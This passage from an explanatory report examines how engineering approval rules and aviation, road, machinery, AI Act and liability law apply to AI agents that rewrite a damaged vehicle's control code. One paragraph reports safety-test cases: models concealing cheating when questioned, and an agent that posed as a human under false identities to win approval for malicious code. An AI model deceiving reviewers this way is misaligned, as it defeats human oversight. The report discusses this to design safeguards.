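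Engineers could approve limits before launch, so that they review a rule in advance instead of a program during the emergency. For the one-axis vehicle, the rule could allow any gain that keeps g·k between 2 and 4.04 for every plausible value of g. The agent could then act within seconds of finishing its tests, with or without a radio link. But that rule doesn't cover the cargo-arm routine. A looser rule, such as allowing any program that keeps the tilt below 0.2, would cover it, but safety would then depend almost entirely on the gate and the monitor. Limits approved in advance are therefore more reliable for mild changes than for new code, which is what the argument for autonomy is about.

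If nobody answers, a vehicle under a veto rule installs the new code, whereas one under an approval rule keeps its fallback. Near Mars, the waiting period for a veto would have to cover up to 44 minutes of signal travel plus the time people need to read the proposal. The vehicle should start the waiting period only after it receives confirmation that someone has the proposal, because it can't receive an objection if its receiver is jammed. A veto rule therefore doesn't help a vehicle that is out of contact.

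Human approval also has weaknesses, because an agent may mislead the reviewer. When asked about their conduct in AISI's cheating tests, models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The Indian Express reports that in another AISI test, an agent created false online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code it had written. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary may therefore approve something quite different from what will run. Reviewers need the code, the raw telemetry, and test results directly from the gate.

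Limits approved in advance are the best default for mild changes, because they work without a communications link and don't require anyone to trust the agent. New code should need approval whenever the vehicle can safely wait for it. The agent could deploy new code without approval only if trusted software has confirmed the fault, no stored controller works, the vehicle will be lost before anyone can answer, and a failure would endanger nobody. This resembles the most limited role that Maranto describes for an agent, a supervisor that steps in only when the flight software can't resolve a critical fault and the vehicle can't wait for mission control. The law may still require approval in some of these cases.

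### What operators allow today

Current demonstrations give AI less freedom than it would need to deploy code without human approval. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modification connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing the core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can change between human and AI control with a switch.

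The F-16 agent chooses how to fly, and proven software still turns its choices into movements of the control surfaces. The tests are a step towards AI that can fight in the air, and DARPA mentions no hardware faults, so they provide no evidence about whether an agent could repair a flight controller. They do show which protections a military operator wanted while it was still learning to trust an agent.

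With a pilot on board, the handover has no signal delay and can't be jammed. However, a switch that restores the original software protects the aircraft from a bad agent only as long as that software can still fly it. NASA's F-15 remained flyable with a frozen tail surface and no adaptation, so its pilot could usefully switch back. On the damaged one-axis vehicle, the same switch would restore the unsuitable original controller, and the pilot would have to counter the tilt by hand.

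## What the law requires of software that changes itself

An agent's repair can be good engineering and still break the law. Regulators approve the design of a vehicle. The manufacturer shows that one type of aircraft, car or machine is safe, and every copy it sells has to match that type. The software is part of the design, so a new version needs new evidence of safety.

This makes sense for ordinary products. A test result applies only to the program that engineers tested, and when all copies are the same, investigators can trace an accident to its cause and fix the whole fleet. But code that an agent writes after a fault runs on a single vehicle, whose hardware no longer matches the approved type.

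Human crews have more freedom because US rules let the pilot in command depart from the operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The crew that controlled the L-1011 with engine thrust didn't need permission. The rules for small drones give the remote pilot the same power. But this power belongs to a person, and it covers how to fly the aircraft, not which software it may carry.

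### Aircraft

Most makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA that regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code and to a test, and show that the tests exercise each condition in each decision. For many objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. This evidence applies to one identified version, so when the code changes, engineers work out what the change affects and repeat that part of the work.

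An agent could quickly write the tests and the tracing records, but it could not independently check its own work or grant the regulator's acceptance. DO-178C has no shortened procedure for a version written in flight.

DO-178C's provision for "user-modifiable" software comes closer. An airline can change such software without going back to the regulator, within limits set at the original certification. The designers must show that a change cannot affect safety even if the airline makes a mistake, and the software that enforces this must meet the same assurance level as the functions it protects. This is easy to show for software that handles company messages, but very hard for a flight controller, which would need a monitor and a fallback that still work after the fault, as in the run-time assurance standard described earlier.

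In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assure the safety of a learned system while they design and validate it, according to passages quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that make it less safe.

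A code-writing agent doesn't fit either category well. The language model's weights can stay fixed for the whole flight, which makes the model learned AI, but the controller it rewrites changes as much as any learning system. The FAA is concerned about behavior that drifts from what engineers checked, so the relevant fact is that the controller changes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications are meant for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. An agent that drafts a repair for a pilot to approve could fall within those levels. An agent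 that installs the repair itself belongs to Level 3, advanced automation, which the first proposal does not cover. EASA's earlier concept paper on Levels 1 and 2 dealt with models that stop learning before approval.

### Road vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) governs software updates for cars, lorries and several other kinds of vehicle. It applies in the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea but not in the US, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. Before approving a vehicle type, an authority assesses how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

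The definition of an update includes a change to configuration parameters. Loading a new gain of 3 in place of 1.5 would therefore count as an update, as would loading a new program. Switching to a stored controller that was part of the approved software probably would not count, because the version stays the same. Applying the rule k = 3/g probably would not count either, if the approved software already contained it.

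Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must check it against the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it, and identify which other systems depend on the part that changes. It must also determine whether the update affects anything an authority approved. UNECE requires a record of each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

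A vehicle that receives wireless updates must also be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails, as Zastrow (2021) explains in a carmaker's presentation. After a hardware fault, the safe state is usually the better choice. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent the car from being driven during installation. These rules may not cover code written on board, because it isn't sent to the vehicle, but the manufacturer's general duties would still apply.

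A car parked on the hard shoulder could meet most of these requirements. The agent could send its code, telemetry and test results to the manufacturer, which could run its own checks and release the result as an update for that one car. If the change affected approved braking or steering functions, the authority might also have to extend the approval, which would take far longer than the occupants would want to wait. Without the manufacturer, the car could not lawfully install the code. The manufacturer's record of the hardware is also a weak basis for the compatibility check, because it lists the parts fitted to the car but not any damage to them.

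### Machinery

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 covers machines such as warehouse robots and self-driving construction equipment. It leaves out aircraft, ships and ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must comply from 20 January 2027, according to Onix's *EU Machinery Regulation*, and until then the older Machinery Directive applies.

Annex III, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023), addresses self-modification more directly than any of the aviation or road rules. It requires designers to prevent the machine or its operators from changing "settings or rules" in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. The rule still allows some self-modification, such as a cleaning robot relearning its route. But almost any change to the controller that keeps a heavy robot upright could lead to a hazardous situation, as the gain of 6 did on the damaged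 one-axis vehicle. To comply, the manufacturer would have to show that a safeguard the agent cannot alter stops a bad controller before it can hurt anyone.

The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change them if doing so could create a hazard. That rules out most changes to the monitor, even though hardware damage can make its old limits wrong. A rule written before sale, such as a tilt limit of 0.4·g, seems to be allowed because the machine applies it without changing it.

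Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" have extra requirements:

- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct them at all times.
- They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and keep it for a year.

The first of these could forbid the cargo-arm repair. If the manufacturer defined the arm's task as moving cargo, swinging it to keep the vehicle upright is arguably a new task. A manufacturer that wants to allow such repairs should define the task broadly and assess the risks of the arm's full range of movement before the sale.

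The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. It is hard to read the term in a way that excludes an agent that rewrites a machine's control logic. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any self-evolving part that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. Keeping the agent away from safety functions would therefore reduce the manufacturer's risk and paperwork.

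Annex III also weakens the case for acting without a person. An autonomous mobile machine that needs a remote supervisor must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may use that function only to stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position, so it can't be used to approve new code. A supervised machine on a building site therefore has to stop if it loses its link to the supervisor.

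### The EU AI Act and its exception for planned changes

The AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A substantial modification, as defined in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

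The law makes an exception for some changes to systems that keep learning. Under *Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools), a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* (European Commission) describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, and lists a change of software architecture among the changes that do call for a new assessment.

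Relearning g and recomputing the gain fits the exception well, because the provider can state the formula, the range of g and the resulting performance. A newly written program is much harder to fit in, since the provider could at most have foreseen that the agent would write something. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses a case in which people add agentic capabilities to a system, whereas here the agent is already on board and changes the rest of the system.

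For most vehicles, this exception can serve only as a model, because Article 43 does not apply to them. Cars, drones, trains and marine equipment are listed in a part of the Act's annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that part. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved machinery to the same part. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, and those for separately listed uses to 2 December 2027.

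The sector rules must reflect the Act's substantive requirements. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components in aviation, it must take into account the Act's chapter on requirements including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For machinery, it must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Neither instruction mentions the exception for planned changes, so the rules for vehicles may not include it.

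Recreational boats are different because they remain in the part of the annex where the full high-risk rules apply. From August 2028, Article 43 could apply directly to a new boat if its AI steering counts as a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the boat. If an agent then rewrote the steering code after a collision, the question would be whether the rewrite was a substantial modification.

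### How a change plan works

US medical device law has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can make it without a new application. In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

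Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, and expects to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan permits new weights but not new inputs or a new purpose. The company can release a retrained version only if it finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a set of scans kept apart from the training data, with no more false alarms than before. Software that also looks for tumours needs a new application however well it performs, because that is a new purpose.

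The FDA recommends limiting a plan for software changes to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically, which are the relevant kind for vehicles. However, a hospital can keep using the previous version while the manufacturer tests the next one, whereas a damaged vehicle often has no earlier version worth using.

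### A plan for a damaged drone

Aviation regulators could borrow this structure, at least for small drones, most of which never go through DO-178C. For medium-risk flights in the EU, the authority approves an operation after the operator has assessed its risks, and a change plan could be part of that assessment. The FAA also regards small uncrewed aircraft as a good place to gain early experience with AI.

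| Part of the plan | Possible content for a damaged drone |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Stored controllers, gains within a stated range, and new code in one replaceable module. No changes to the monitor, fallback, promotion gate or flight boundary |
| Conditions for use | Trusted software has confirmed the fault, no stored controller works, and the drone cannot wait for a person |
| Tests | Proven limits on running time and commands, then 3,000 fresh simulated recoveries without a failure across all plausible damage |
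| Limits in flight | Lower speed and height, no flight over people, one repair, then the nearest safe landing |
| Records | Telemetry, diagnosis, every version written (including rejected ones), test results, and each intervention by the monitor |
| After landing | The new code expires, and the drone stays on the ground until a person has examined it and repaired the hardware |

By the 3/n rule, the simulated recoveries would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate in the simulator. The authority would have to decide whether that is enough.

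The last row makes the plan easier to accept, because the authority would be approving a few minutes of flight to a landing place rather than a new design for the rest of the drone's life. The records must be kept in storage that the agent can add to but not edit, or they would be of little use to an investigator.

### Listing causes or limiting effects

A sceptical regulator could object that such a plan would not work for an agent. The company with the brain-scan software knows what will change and can describe it. But an agent is most useful after a fault that nobody listed, so the plan would have to approve whatever code the damage requires, which no authority can assess in advance.

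A plan can limit what the code is able to do, whatever the fault was. Suppose a multicopter flies level over empty land at no more than 15 metres per second and 50 metres above the ground. A separate unit, with its own battery and position receiver, cuts the motors if the drone comes too close to the edge of the area. The fall takes about 3.2 seconds, so the drone travels about 48 metres forwards, ignoring wind and air resistance. If the unit needs half a second to react, the drone travels another 7.5 metres. To keep the wreck within the area, the cut-off line needs to be about 55 metres inside the edge, plus a margin for wind.

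That calculation does not use g or k. It is valid for a broken motor, a bent arm or a missing minus sign, as long as the speed and height limits hold and the unit itself still works. A tilt limit is weaker because the safe tilt depends on the diagnosis.

I find the reply convincing for people on the ground but much less so for the vehicle, because this kind of limit works by destroying it. The limit also doesn't help an airliner, or a drone over a city, which may have no harmless place to crash within reach.

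The AI Act's exception covers changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance. A plan that limits the effects of changes determines only the performance, so it would be hard to fit within the exception. It would fit more easily under the Machinery Regulation, whose test is whether a change could lead to a hazardous situation.

### Spacecraft and military vehicles

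There is no general airworthiness certificate for spacecraft flight software. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorize and supervise their companies' space activities, but the licences they issue deal mainly with launch, re-entry, radio use and debris. The agency or company that runs a mission mostly sets its own software rules, as JAXA did after losing Hitomi. A probe near Mars is therefore the easiest case legally, and it is also one of the best for engineering reasons. A satellite in a crowded orbit is a harder case because a faulty thruster program could cause a collision.

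Armed forces generally certify their own aircraft. The AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, however, calls for renewed testing after a system changes, to check that its safety features still work. A commander may accept more risk to a vehicle in combat, but a weapon that rewrites its own control code in the field would still have to meet that requirement.

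### Who is liable when the code fails

An agent can't be sued, and the FAA's roadmap places responsibility for meeting safety requirements on the system's designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself". The responsible party could still be the vehicle's manufacturer, the supplier of the language model, or the operator.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale when judging whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control.

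If an agent's repair makes a drone crash through someone's roof, the EU Product Liability Directive lets the householder claim from the manufacturer, provided the manufacturer supplied the agent and kept control of it. In that case, the householder may also be able to claim from the model's supplier as the maker of a defective component. If the operator installed the agent without the manufacturer's involvement, and this substantially modified the drone, the operator takes on the manufacturer's liability. Some countries, including Germany and the UK, also hold an aircraft's operator or owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. The directive does not cover damage to the drone itself, so contracts and insurance determine who bears that loss.

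The hardest question may be causation, because the drone was already damaged and might have hit the roof on its fallback controller too. To decide this, a court would need the telemetry, the code that was running and a simulation of what the fallback controller would have done. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a manufacturer takes a legal risk if its vehicles overwrite the code from their failed repairs.

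US product liability is mostly state law, so outcomes could vary by state. Military contractors have a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A contractor could struggle to show that the government had approved precise specifications for code that an AI agent wrote after the vehicle was hit.

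The 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state liable for damage its spacecraft causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. For a collision in space, the state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. A government that licenses a satellite with a code-writing agent therefore has its own reason to ask what code the agent may change.
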